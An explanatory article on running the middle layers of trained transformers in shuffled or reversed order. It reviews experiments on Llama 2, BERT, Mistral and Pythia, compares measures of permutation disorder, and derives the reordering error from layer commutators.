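# Random shuffling versus reversal of the middle layers of transformers

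## Middle layers, execution order and how disorder is measured

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, before converting the result into a prediction such as the next token. The designers choose the order of the layers before training. Training then adjusts each layer's weights, the numbers that determine what the layer computes, while the layer stays in its position. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) point out that existing language models run their layers in the same order for every input, and they propose a model that chooses the order for each problem.

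The layers of a trained model can be run in a different order. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, running the middle layers of several language models in random order and in exactly reversed order. Performance fell gradually in both cases, and reversal did more damage. Whether reversal is also the more disordered arrangement depends on how disorder is measured. It is as disordered as possible by one standard measure, but no more disordered than the original order by another.

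### The residual stream

Inside a transformer, each token has one vector that runs the whole length of the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It takes the vector as input, computes a second vector of the same length, and adds the two together. Write $x_l$ for the residual stream when layer $l$ starts and $f_l$ for the function that layer $l$ computes. Then

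$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

The term $f_l(x_l)$ is the layer's update. After any layer, the stream is the token's starting vector plus all the updates so far.

A "layer" here means one whole transformer block. Its attention part moves information between tokens, and its feed-forward network (also called an MLP) works on each token separately. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes the block as two additions in a row, attention first and the MLP second, so the MLP's input includes what attention added. The Pythia models instead run the two parts side by side on the same input, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) explain in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. In both designs, $f_l$ is the combined update from the two parts.

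The addition only works if $x_l$ and $f_l(x_l)$ have the same length. So every layer takes and returns a vector of that length, and any layer's output can serve as any other layer's input. In TabPFN-3, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, all 24 layers examined in *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) use vectors of length 512. In image networks, the dimensions often change between layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) reordered the modules of a trained image classifier in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, but they had to leave out the modules that shrink the image and swap only those with compatible dimensions.

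If the layer sizes match, the rearranged program will run, but its output may not be sensible. Veit and colleagues found a similar problem when they deleted layers rather than moving them. They built a conventional image network, a VGG, with 128 channels at every layer so that they could remove any layer. Removing any single one dropped accuracy to chance. In a residual network of 54 modules, removing one made no noticeable difference, apart from a modest effect at the modules that shrink the image. The sizes fitted in both networks, but only the residual network had the running sum.

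Layer order matters only because $f_l$ computes its update from what the stream contains when layer $l$ runs. If every layer produced a fixed update, rearranging the layers would change nothing, since the updates would add up to the same total in any order.

Some recent models depart from the simple equation. In *mHC*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) widened the single stream into several parallel streams with learned mixing between them, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four. This multi-stream update multiplies the old state by a mixing matrix, whereas the standard update carries it forward unchanged (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026, *Ablate and Rescue*). Another design, Attention Residuals, replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum of earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives its formula, in which each layer has its own learned parameters for choosing the weights, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*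 (2026) describes a large model that uses it. Anyone reordering such a model would have to decide whether the mixing parameters move with the layer or stay at the position. This question does not arise for the models that Sun and colleagues rearranged (Llama 2, BERT, Mistral and Pythia), because each has a single stream.

### Which layers count as the middle

The experiments leave the layers at both ends of the stack in place because disturbing them damages the model so badly that it would hide any other effect. Lad and colleagues swapped neighboring layers, one pair at a time, in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Swapping the first two layers was catastrophic in both families. Swapping the last two was catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Swapping layers in between did little damage.

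Measurements on undisturbed models support the same conclusion. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the first and last layers turn the stream vector by nearly a right angle, while most middle layers turn it by small and similar amounts.

There is no agreed boundary for the middle layers. Sun and colleagues compared the residual stream at different depths and found two distinct beginning layers and two distinct ending layers in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. The 40-layer 13B model divided into layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle, and a final layer or two. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) places a change at layer 25, after which the layers form another group that are similar to each other. In practice, "middle layers" means those left after the experimenter excludes the first few and the last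 few. Sun and colleagues varied the cut, starting from the center of the stack and widening the rearranged region step by step until it included nearly every layer.

Most of the models in these experiments are frozen, meaning that nobody changes the weights after rearranging the layers. Their scores therefore show how much the trained order mattered to layers that had never run in any other. A model that trains further can adapt to its new order, and its score then reflects the adaptation as well. BERT is the exception in the work of Sun and colleagues. Its standard evaluation includes a round of further training, so they also report results for a frozen BERT in which only an added output layer could change. *LayerShuffle* (2024) shows what training can achieve. It gives its vision transformers a new random layer order with every batch of training images, so that each layer learns to work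 at any position.

### Shuffling and reversal

Shuffling means running a set of layers in a random order, and reversal means running them in the opposite of the trained order. Both run each layer exactly once. For layers 10 to 14, reversal gives 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, and one possible shuffle is 12, 10, 14, 11, 13. In both cases, layer 9 feeds whichever layer now comes first, and layer 15 takes the output of whichever comes last.

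Reordering runs each layer exactly once, so a shuffled model and a reversed model have the same layers and weights, take the same number of steps, and differ only in order. Garcia's interchange test, in which two layers trade places, counts as reordering, but his replacement test does not, because it overwrites one layer's weights with another's, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. Sun and colleagues also tried skipping the middle layers, running them all in parallel, and repeating the central one, none of which counts as reordering here.

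Researchers have randomized layer order in different ways. Sun and colleagues shuffled one continuous run of middle layers and averaged over ten random draws. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) kept a random selection of layers in place and permuted the rest, with 100 permuted models for each number of fixed layers, so the layers that moved could be anywhere in the stack, including the ends. Veit and colleagues swapped varying numbers of randomly chosen pairs, producing disorder that ranged from slight to severe. A "shuffled" model in one paper may therefore be much more scrambled than one in another, and comparing them requires a common scale.

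A separate line of work reorders the words of the input and uses confusingly similar terms. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) concerns models trained on text whose words, or short runs of words, were scrambled. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compares reversing text with randomly shuffling it, and finds reversed text the more useful addition when a model computes a numerical summary of a passage. It attributes this to reversal preserving the passage's sequential structure, whereas shuffling breaks up local dependencies. This result does not bear directly on layer order, because reordering layers leaves the text and every token's position unchanged.

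### Measures of disorder

Number the layers in the set 1 to $n$ in their trained order. An inversion is a pair of layers that now runs the other way around: the layer with the higher number runs before the one with the lower number. With $n$ layers there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of inversions $I$ lies between zero, for the trained order, and $n(n-1)/2$, for reversal. Kendall's tau converts the count to a scale from 1 to −1:

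$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4I}{n(n-1)}$$

Tau is 1 when every pair of layers runs in its trained order, 0 when half the pairs do, and −1 when none do. Veit and colleagues used tau to measure how much they had reordered their image network, and error rose smoothly as tau fell.

Small rearrangements create few inversions. Swapping two neighboring layers, as Lad and colleagues did, creates one. Swapping two layers that sit $d$ places apart creates $2d-1$, because the two layers reverse order with each other and each also reverses order with the $d-1$ layers between them.

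Inversions are counted over pairs of layers, while displacement is the number of positions a single layer has moved from its trained place. The sum of the displacements over all layers is called Spearman's footrule, and dividing it by $n$ gives the mean displacement per layer. *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2021) works out the footrule's average and spread over random orders.

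The last measure is the mean consecutive gap. For each pair of layers that run one directly after the other in the new order, the gap is how far apart they were in the trained order. If layer 12 now feeds layer 5, for example, the gap is 7. The measure averages this gap over all consecutive pairs, and it equals 1 for the trained order.

Three layers are few enough to list every possible order. These values, and those for 16 layers below, are calculated from the definitions, not measured on a model.

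| Order of running | Inverted pairs | Inversions | Tau | Mean displacement | Mean consecutive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (trained) | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 and 2, 1 and 3 | 2 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | 2 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 (reversal) | all three | 3 | −1 | 1.33 | 1 |

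Even at this size the measures disagree. The order 2, 3, 1 has the same mean displacement as reversal, but it keeps one pair (2 before 3) in the trained order. Reversal has the most inversions in the table and, together with the trained order, the smallest gap. The table also shows a weakness of shuffling very small sets. On average, one random draw in six is the trained order and another is reversal, so an average over a few draws can include unaltered models.

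*A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings* (2012) cites a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Ron Graham that total displacement is always at least the number of inversions and at most twice that number. The consecutive gap is not bounded in this way by either measure.

### Sixteen layers, reversed and shuffled

Sixteen layers are a more realistic case, since Llama 2 7B has 32. They form 120 pairs. In the table below, the values for reversal come from direct counting. The values for shuffling are averages over all possible orders, with the standard deviation (the typical distance of a single draw from the average) in brackets where it is informative.

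| Measure, 16 layers | Trained order | Reversal | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversions, out of 120 pairs | 0 | 120 | 60 (about 11) |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | −1 | 0 (0.19) |
| Mean displacement | 0 | 8 | 5.3 (0.9) |
| Mean consecutive gap | 1 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Consecutive couples that were trained neighbors, out of 15 | 15 | 15 | 1.9 |
| The same, still in their trained direction | 15 | 0 | 0.9 |

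The values in the random column come from known formulas. A random order reverses each pair of layers with probability one half, so 16 layers have 60 inversions on average. *Poisson approximation for large permutation groups* (2024) gives the variance as $n(n-1)(2n+5)/72$, which is about 123 for 16 layers, so the standard deviation is about 11. Ekhad and Zeilberger give $(n^2-1)/3$ for the average total displacement, which is 85, or 5.3 per layer. The formula for the gap, $(n+1)/3$, comes from linguistics. *The optimality of syntactic dependency distances* (2020) uses it for the average distance between linked words when the words of a sentence form a chain and are put in random order. It also applies to the layers, which form a chain because each is linked to the next.

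Each measure describes the updates already in the residual stream when a layer runs. In the trained order, layer 7 of the set runs after layers 1 to 6 have added their updates. Under reversal, it runs after layers 16 down to 8 instead, so the stream lacks six updates it had in training and contains nine that used to come later. These differences are the fifteen inversions that involve layer 7. A random order produces half as many on average. Displacement depends only on the number of updates, and layer 7 now runs after nine instead of six, a shift of three places. The gap is the distance, in the trained order, to the layer that made the most recent update. Under reversal that is layer 8, which is adjacent to layer 7 but used to run after it. In a random order, unless layer 7 runs first, the gap averages 4.4 places. The average over all sixteen layers is 5.7 because layers near the ends of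 the set have longer gaps.

Reversal thus keeps every layer next to its original neighbors but reverses the order of every pair. Shuffling separates most neighbors and reverses only about half of the pairs, whether the layers were originally close together or far apart. Sun and colleagues suggest that random order might do better because it preserves at least as many pairwise relations as full reversal. This is correct, since reversal has the lowest possible score, −1, but it does not account for reversal's advantage in keeping neighboring layers together.

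The gap of 1 covers only the fifteen junctions inside the set, not the two at its edges, where it meets the untouched layers before and after it. Under reversal, the last early layer feeds into layer 16 and layer 1 feeds into the first late layer, both jumps of 16 places in trained depth. A random order has an average jump of 8.5 at each edge. With the edges included, the mean gap is about 2.8 for reversal and 6 for shuffling. Reversal's mean is still much smaller, but both of its long jumps are where the middle layers meet the more fragile ends of the stack.

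The comparison between the two columns is also less sensitive to which random orders are drawn than it might seem. Sixteen layers have about 21 trillion possible orders, and reversal's 120 inversions are more than five standard deviations above the random average. Sun and colleagues averaged ten draws, which reduces the uncertainty in the mean inversion count to about 3.5. At least with sixteen layers and ten draws, the average of the draws is therefore very unlikely to resemble reversal.

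Random orders are much less useful for finding out which kind of disorder harms performance. Among random orders of 16 layers, inversions and total displacement have a correlation of about 0.94, calculated from Ekhad and Zeilberger's formulas. If an experimenter draws a hundred shuffles and finds that the ones with more inversions perform worse, they will find nearly the same pattern for displacement.

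Disorder usually separates neighboring layers, but reversal keeps them together, which makes it an informative order to test. Compared with a typical shuffle, reversal lowers tau from 0 to −1 and raises mean displacement from 5.3 to 8, both changes for the worse, but it shrinks the consecutive gap from 5.7 to 1. Reversal should do less damage than shuffling if a layer's performance depends only on having a familiar neighbor just before it, but more if it depends on how many earlier updates are already in the stream, or on which ones. A difference in benchmark scores between the two orders is the net result of all these changes. Tau cannot separate them because it gives every pair of layers the same weight, whether they were adjacent or fifteen layers apart in training.

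## The experiment on Llama 2, BERT, Mistral and Pythia

Sun and colleagues first asked whether several layers of a trained transformer could be merged into one. That led them to ask whether the middle layers use a common representation, so that a pattern in the residual stream has the same meaning in each layer. Their first experiments suggested that they do. Llama 2 7B kept working when they skipped a single middle layer or switched it with the next one, and the residual stream pointed in similar directions throughout the middle layers. A second experiment showed that these layers are nevertheless not copies of each other. When the researchers replaced the weights of each middle layer with those of the central layer, scores quickly fell to the level of guessing.

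The middle layers seem to do different jobs on shared material, which raises the question of whether the jobs have to come in a particular order. The paper's title comes from an analogy that compares the layers to a line of painters who pass a canvas along, each adding a few strokes. If the painters change places, some of the background may go on after the foreground, but they still produce a picture. Shuffling and reversing the layers tested how far this analogy holds for real models. Sun and colleagues released the paper in July 2024 and published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in April 2025.

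### The models and the rearranged band

Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of about 202 million parameters each and writes text one token at a time. BERT-Large is much smaller, with 24 layers and 340 million parameters in total. It takes in a whole passage at once, and people use it mainly to classify text. Sun and colleagues also ran some experiments on the larger Llama 2 models, which have 40 and 80 layers, and checked their results on Mistral and Pythia.

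Each test rearranged a band of $M$ consecutive layers and left the rest alone. The band is centered on layer 16 in Llama 2 7B and layer 12 in BERT. The smallest band is that layer alone, so rearranging it leaves the model unchanged. Each step adds one layer on each side, so $M$ takes the values 1, 3, 5 and so on. With $M = 5$ in Llama 2 7B, the band is layers 14 to 18. Under reversal, layer 13 feeds layer 18, the band runs in descending order to layer 14, and layer 14 feeds layer 19.

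In Llama 2 7B, a band of up to 27 layers excludes the two distinct layers at each end. Bands of 29 or 31 layers include some of these end layers, so scores at those widths combine the effect of reordering the middle with damage to the ends.

Each width has only one reversed order, so the reversal score comes from a single run. The shuffling score is the average over ten random orders.

### How the scores were combined

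The experiment tested Llama 2 on five benchmarks. ARC consists of science exam questions, and GSM8K of math word problems. HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. In WinoGrande, the model has to choose which of two things a sentence refers to. In LAMBADA, it has to predict a word from a long preceding passage, which is the task most similar to its training.

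To put them on one scale, Sun and colleagues normalized each score. If $a$ is the score of the rearranged model, $g$ the score of guessing and $b$ the score of the intact model, the normalized score is

$$s = \frac{a - g}{b - g}$$

The normalized score is 0 for guessing and 1 for the intact model. If a test has four options per question and the intact model gets 75% right, a rearranged model that gets 50% right scores $(50-25)/(75-25) = 0.5$. When the intact model barely beats guessing, the denominator is small, so a handful of questions can change the score a lot.

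The main score for Llama 2 is the median of five normalized benchmark scores, which is the third best, so it does not reflect how far the two worst scores fall. The third-best benchmark may also differ between the shuffled and reversed models, in which case their medians come from different tests.

For BERT they used seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether a review is positive. They left out two GLUE tasks that required too much computation, and averaged the scores on the rest without normalizing them. Guessing earns a fair number of points on these tasks, so BERT's average cannot drop to zero, and its slope cannot be compared with Llama 2's to decide which model is more robust.

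More importantly, BERT receives further training on each task after its layers have moved, so it can adapt to the reversed order, except in the version that Sun and colleagues kept frozen. The Llama 2 models received no training after their layers moved, so they are better evidence about the trained order.

### Shuffling, reversal and the alternatives

Sun and colleagues describe both shuffling and reversal as showing "graceful degradation", a gradual decline as the band widens. In Llama 2 7B and in BERT, shuffling did better than reversal. In their summary, *Exploring the Functional Roles of Transformer Layers*, Nain and Pickett (2024), two of the paper's four authors, also describe the two orders together, calling the effect of reversing or randomizing the order "less harmful than initially expected".

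The paper also compares the reordered models with three other treatments of the same middle layers. From best to worst, the ranking is:

| Treatment of the middle layers | What runs | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Every layer once | About half the pairs in trained order |
| Reversal | Every layer once | No pair in trained order |
| Parallel running | Every layer once, all on the same input | None |
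| Skipping | Nothing | None |
| Repeating the central layer | One layer, $M$ times | None |

Only a looped version of parallel running, which sends the result through the same layers several times, scored higher than shuffling.

The text ranks these treatments but doesn't quantify the differences between them, so it supports the claim that reversal did more damage than shuffling, but not any claim about how much more.

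The comparison with skipping is the most informative. Running the middle layers in exactly reversed order still worked better than skipping them. If layers run out of order added only noise to the residual stream, skipping them would have been better, so their updates must on balance still have been useful to the layers at the end of the stack. This conclusion does not depend on the size of the gap between shuffling and reversal.

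Reversal's lead over parallel running looks just as striking at first, because it seems to say that layers in the wrong order do better than layers in no order. Sun and colleagues call the result curious. There may be a plain reason for it. They fed the same input $x$ to all $M$ layers and passed on the average of the results. If what they averaged was each layer's full output, $x + f_i(x)$, then the late layers received

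$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} f_i(x)$$

where the sum runs over the band. A normal stack adds every update in full. Here each one is shrunk by a factor of $M$, so with 15 layers in parallel each contributes a fifteenth of its usual amount, and the wider the band, the closer the arrangement comes to skipping it. The looped version fits this account, since the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to $M$. Reversal may have won because its updates kept their size, and the comparison then has little to say about order.

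Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, also ran layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel, but they added the layers' updates in full instead of averaging them. They measured perplexity, a score for next-token prediction that is lower when the model is better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The intact model scored 6.2. It scored 9.3 with layers 17 to 27 in parallel and 9.1 with layers 15 to 25 shuffled. The two ranges overlap heavily but are not identical. The model therefore did about as well when the layers received none of each other's updates as when they received them in random order.

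Shuffling about a third of the layers in Llama 2 7B raised perplexity by almost half, which gives an idea of what "graceful" means here. The shuffled model still predicts text far better than chance, but it is clearly worse than the original. Calvo González and colleagues drew a new random order for every pass through the model, so their figure is based on many more than ten orders. They also agree with Sun and colleagues about skipping, finding that they could remove only a few consecutive layers before perplexity rose significantly. They did not test reversal, so their experiment cannot supply the missing number.

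### Mistral and Pythia

Sun and colleagues found much the same behavior in Mistral as in Llama 2. Pythia was less robust to reordering.

Pythia's result raises doubts about the idea that a shared representation is enough to let layers be reordered. The researchers used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, to compare the residual stream at different depths in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Even the 70-million-parameter model showed a clear beginning, middle and end, as Llama 2 does. Pythia's middle layers look alike by this measure but tolerate reordering less well. The researchers warn that high cosine similarity may indicate a shared representation but does not prove one. Two layers can receive very similar vectors and still depend on the small differences between them.

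It is unclear why Pythia is more fragile. It runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, while Llama 2 runs them in sequence, but the models were also trained differently, and comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of these differences. The two extra models do show that tolerance of reordering varies between language models of similar design, so a result from Llama 2 cannot be assumed to hold for transformers in general.

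### Which tasks suffered most

Scores on ARC and GSM8K fell fastest under most treatments, including reversal, skipping and parallel running. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They suggest that some step-by-step reasoning takes place within a single pass through the layers. If one layer computes an intermediate result that another uses, the first must run before the second.

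This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support it. Skipping layers produces the same pattern without putting any layer out of order, so GSM8K and ARC may just be sensitive to any disturbance of the middle layers. To show that they are sensitive to *order*, the paper would have to compare how much each task's score drops when the layers are reordered with how much it drops when the same layers are skipped, which it does not do. If a task depends especially on order, its score should drop more under reordering than its drop under skipping would predict.

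The way GSM8K is scored also matters. The model has to write out a whole solution, with every token passing through the rearranged layers, and one mistake can spoil the answer. If a problem takes four calculations and a disturbed model gets each right 90% of the time, it solves the problem only about two-thirds of the time. A multiple-choice question doesn't require a chain of written steps like this. In the paper's example, Llama 2 7B was asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes while a few of its central layers ran in parallel. It set up the correct multiplications but got all three products wrong, giving $3 \times 42$ as 142, for instance.

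Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, show that the scoring method alone can change which layers appear to matter. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. When they scored the models by the probability assigned to each answer, the damage came mainly from removing the earliest layers. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops. They removed layers rather than reordering them, but the same difference in scoring could make GSM8K look unusually dependent on the middle layers compared with HellaSwag.

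Scoring probably does not explain everything, because scores on ARC, a multiple-choice test, also fell steeply. Song and colleagues found a similar contrast between two multiple-choice tests. Removing middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B made almost no difference on HellaSwag, but on MathQA, a set of math problems, removing layers did damage into the middle of the model, though the drops were small. Mathematics may therefore depend more on the middle layers. ARC is less clear evidence about reasoning, since a model can fail a science question because it has lost a fact.

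### One reversal against ten shuffles

Sun and colleagues average the results over ten random orders, which is a reasonable summary of shuffling. But they do not show the spread, so we cannot tell how unusual reversal is. If single shuffles vary widely, the average could be clearly better than the reversed model even though several of the ten did worse than reversal. Reversal would then be one bad order among many, whereas it would be unusually bad if all ten shuffles had beaten it.

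Ten draws limit what any one width can show, even in the second case. If reversal were no different from an order picked at random, it would still come last out of eleven about 9% of the time. The case for a real difference therefore depends on the pattern holding across many widths and in more than one model. The many widths add less evidence than their number suggests, because neighboring points on the reversal curve are closely related. All the bands have the same center, so a wider reversed band contains the narrower one, still reversed.

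In very narrow bands, some of the random draws will be the trained order or the reversal. The table shows how quickly this stops mattering as the band widens. Its last column gives how far the average Kendall's tau of ten draws typically falls from the long-run average of 0. All values follow from the definitions.

| Layers in the band | Possible orders | Chance that ten draws include the trained order | Typical error in the average tau of ten draws |
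|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 84% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 120 | 8% | 0.13 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.003% | 0.08 |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | practically none | 0.06 |

When three layers are shuffled, ten draws will usually include one or two intact models and one or two reversed ones. Both are legitimate random orders, but they make the shuffled score partly an average of the intact and reversed scores it is meant to be compared with. With nine or more layers this problem disappears, and ten draws are enough to estimate the average amount of disorder quite well. They may still be too few to estimate the average *score*, because two orders with the same tau can do different amounts of damage.

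Because the center was fixed, the experiment also doesn't show whether the results depend on position. Calvo González and colleagues shuffled every possible run of consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B and found that the increase in perplexity depended on the run's position as well as its length. Shuffling the early layers or the last two raised perplexity significantly, while shuffling long stretches in between raised it little. Reversing every run in the same way would show whether reversal's disadvantage is the same throughout the middle or comes mainly from one part of it. Each band has only one reversed order, so reversing many different bands is also the nearest one can get to repeating the experiment.

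### Newer language models

BERT dates from 2018, and Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Pythia from 2023. No published study seems to have both shuffled and reversed the middle layers of a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Studies of newer models have tested parts of the question. Lad and colleagues included Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 in their swaps of neighboring layers, and Garcia exchanged pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Exchanging two layers creates much less disorder than rearranging a whole band of layers, so neither study shows how shuffling and reversing the middle layers would affect these models.

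A replication might need a different design. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports that in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, skipping or repeating a run of layers ruined accuracy if the run extended across layer 6, and that the layers after layer 25 form a separate group. A band centered on layer 18 would cross the boundary at layer 25 once it held 17 layers, and the one at layer 6 once it held 27. Shuffling or reversing a band that wide would mix layers from different groups, and the damage might come more from crossing the boundary than from changing the order within the middle. Placing the band between the two boundaries would avoid this.

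### The explanation from agreement with training

Sun and colleagues suggest that shuffling may do better than reversal because no random order can agree less with the trained order than reversal does. That is true by definition, but it leads to a prediction about scores only if we also assume that a model does better when more pairs of its layers run in the trained order. They neither test this assumption nor give a reason for it.

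The ten shuffles could have been used to test whether agreement is what counts, since orders with a higher tau should then tend to score higher. Ten random orders of the 15 layers in the band will typically range in tau from about −0.3 to 0.3, but averaging their scores hides any such trend.

The premise can also be made precise enough to predict how much more damage reversal should do, which would be more informative than the ranking alone. If every inversion harms the model equally, then shuffling, which inverts half the pairs on average, should do half the damage of reversal at every width. For example, if the reversed model had a normalized score of 0.6, the shuffled average should be 0.8. A shuffled average well below that would mean that shuffling also does harm in some way other than through inversions, for instance by separating layers that were neighbors in training. An average well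 above it would mean that the inversions only reversal produces are more harmful than the others.

Two findings show that agreement cannot be the whole explanation. A model with its middle layers skipped has no inversions, since the remaining layers run in their trained order, yet it scored below the reversed model. It is reasonable to reply that agreement matters only between arrangements that run the same layers, but that makes agreement one influence among several. The second finding is that in TabPFN-3, a transformer for tables of data, Gong and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy under reversal than under shuffling. Since reversal has the least possible agreement with the trained order in any model, agreement cannot explain why shuffling does better in one model and reversal in another. Explaining that requires knowing what a layer uses from the updates before it, and what goes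 wrong in its own update when some of them are missing or others have arrived early.

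## Why running layers out of order causes error

Swapping two layers changes the input each one uses to compute its update. The layer that used to run second no longer receives the other layer's update, and the layer that used to run first now receives an update that it didn't receive in training. The error combines the effects of these two changes. If the layers are linear, meaning that each update is a fixed matrix times the input, simple algebra gives the error exactly.

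### Two linear layers

Let one layer add $Ax$ to the residual stream $x$, and another add $Bx$. If A runs first, the result is

$$(I+B)(I+A)x = x + Ax + Bx + BAx$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged and stands for the stream carrying its contents forward. The last term, $BAx$, is B's response to what A added. If B runs first, the result is

$$(I+A)(I+B)x = x + Ax + Bx + ABx$$

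The first three terms are the same in both orders, so the results differ only by $(BA - AB)x$. The matrix $BA - AB$ is the commutator of the two layers. If it is zero, the layers commute and their order makes no difference.

For a numerical example, take a stream of just two numbers and the matrices

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

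In a toy example, the residual stream holds two numbers and starts at (1, 1). Layer A adds 0.2 times the second number to the first, and layer B adds 0.3 times the first number to the second.

| Order | After one layer | After both layers |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (1.2, 1) | (1.2, 1.36) |
| B, then A | (1, 1.3) | (1.26, 1.3) |

The commutator is

$$BA - AB = \begin{pmatrix} -0.06 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

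Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (−0.06, 0.06), which is exactly the difference between the two final vectors. Its length is 0.085. Skipping a layer causes a larger error, 0.21 without A and 0.36 without B, because it loses a whole update, while swapping changes only the small product term. This is probably why the models of Sun and colleagues did better with their middle layers reversed than with them skipped.

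Without the residual stream, the two identity matrices disappear, along with the terms that both orders share. The outputs in the example would be (0, 0.06) and (0.06, 0), which have nothing in common. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* reports a related experiment with small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. In a plain network, swapping neighboring layers reduced accuracy to chance. Adding layer normalization did not help, but adding skip connections, which create the running sum, prevented almost all of the drop in accuracy.

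Two layers can have a small commutator because both products are small or because the products are nearly equal. Some evidence supports each explanation in trained language models. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, computed Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a layer's update responds to small changes in its input. In more than 30 models, the input directions to which layers responded most strongly tended to line up across depth, and so did the directions of their responses. In the ideal case they analyze, every layer stretches the same set of directions by different amounts, so all layers commute. Real models only approach this case, and only in their strongest directions. *Residual Alignment* (2024) describes a similar alignment in image networks, which disappears when the skip connections are removed.

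Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compared the strongest output directions of each layer with the strongest input directions of the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, the overlap was at or near chance level, which would tend to keep the products small. This is compatible with the alignment that Aubry and colleagues found, because layers can share both input directions and output directions with one another while the inputs and outputs lie in different parts of the stream. Fernando and Guitchounts gave each layer a single token in isolation, so their matrices leave out everything that attention moves between tokens.

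### Many layers

With $n$ linear layers, numbered in their trained order, multiplying out the whole product gives

$$(I+A_n)\cdots(I+A_1) = I + \sum_i A_i + \sum_{i<j} A_j A_i + \cdots$$

The dots stand for products of three or more matrices. If each update is small compared with the stream, products of two matrices are smaller still, and products of three are even smaller. Dropping the terms represented by the dots gives a second-order approximation.

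Rearranging the layers leaves the single terms alone. A pair that still runs in its trained order also keeps its product $A_jA_i$, whereas an inverted pair has $A_iA_j$ in its place. To second order, the trained output minus the rearranged output is therefore

$$E = \sum_{\text{inverted pairs } i<j} (A_jA_i - A_iA_j)\,x$$

The error is a sum of commutators, one for each inverted pair of layers. This gives a reason for inversions to matter, which Kendall's tau alone does not. Tau counts the inversions but doesn't account for differences between their commutators, some of which may be much larger than others or point in opposite directions. The consecutive gap does not appear in the formula, so a layer's immediate predecessor has no special role. The junctions where the rearranged band meets the untouched layers have no special role either, because no pair that includes an untouched layer is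 inverted.

A puzzle published by the trading firm Jane Street made it possible to test how much information the pairs contain. The firm broke a trained residual network of 48 blocks into pieces and released them with the network's original predictions. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, notes that swapping two such blocks causes an error of roughly the product of their update sizes, as the formula implies. After putting the blocks into a rough order, Park swapped each of the 1,128 possible pairs and recorded whether the predictions got better or worse. Only 0.38% of triples gave contradictory results, implying that A belongs before B, B before C and C before A.

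Park ranked the blocks from these comparisons and then swapped neighbors whenever that reduced the error. After 37 swaps he had the exact trained order. Without the ranking, the same procedure reached that order from the rough one in 122 swaps. So it can still be possible to recover the full order of blocks that nearly commute. However, the puzzle network was simpler than a transformer, with a stream of only 48 numbers and no attention or normalization in its blocks.

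### Nonlinear layers

Real layers are not matrices, but the same argument works if their response to a small change is nearly linear. Let $x$ now hold the vectors of all the tokens together, since attention lets one token's vector affect another's update. If layer $i$ runs just before layer $j$, then layer $j$ makes the update

$$f_j(x + f_i(x)) \approx f_j(x) + f_j'(x)\,f_i(x)$$

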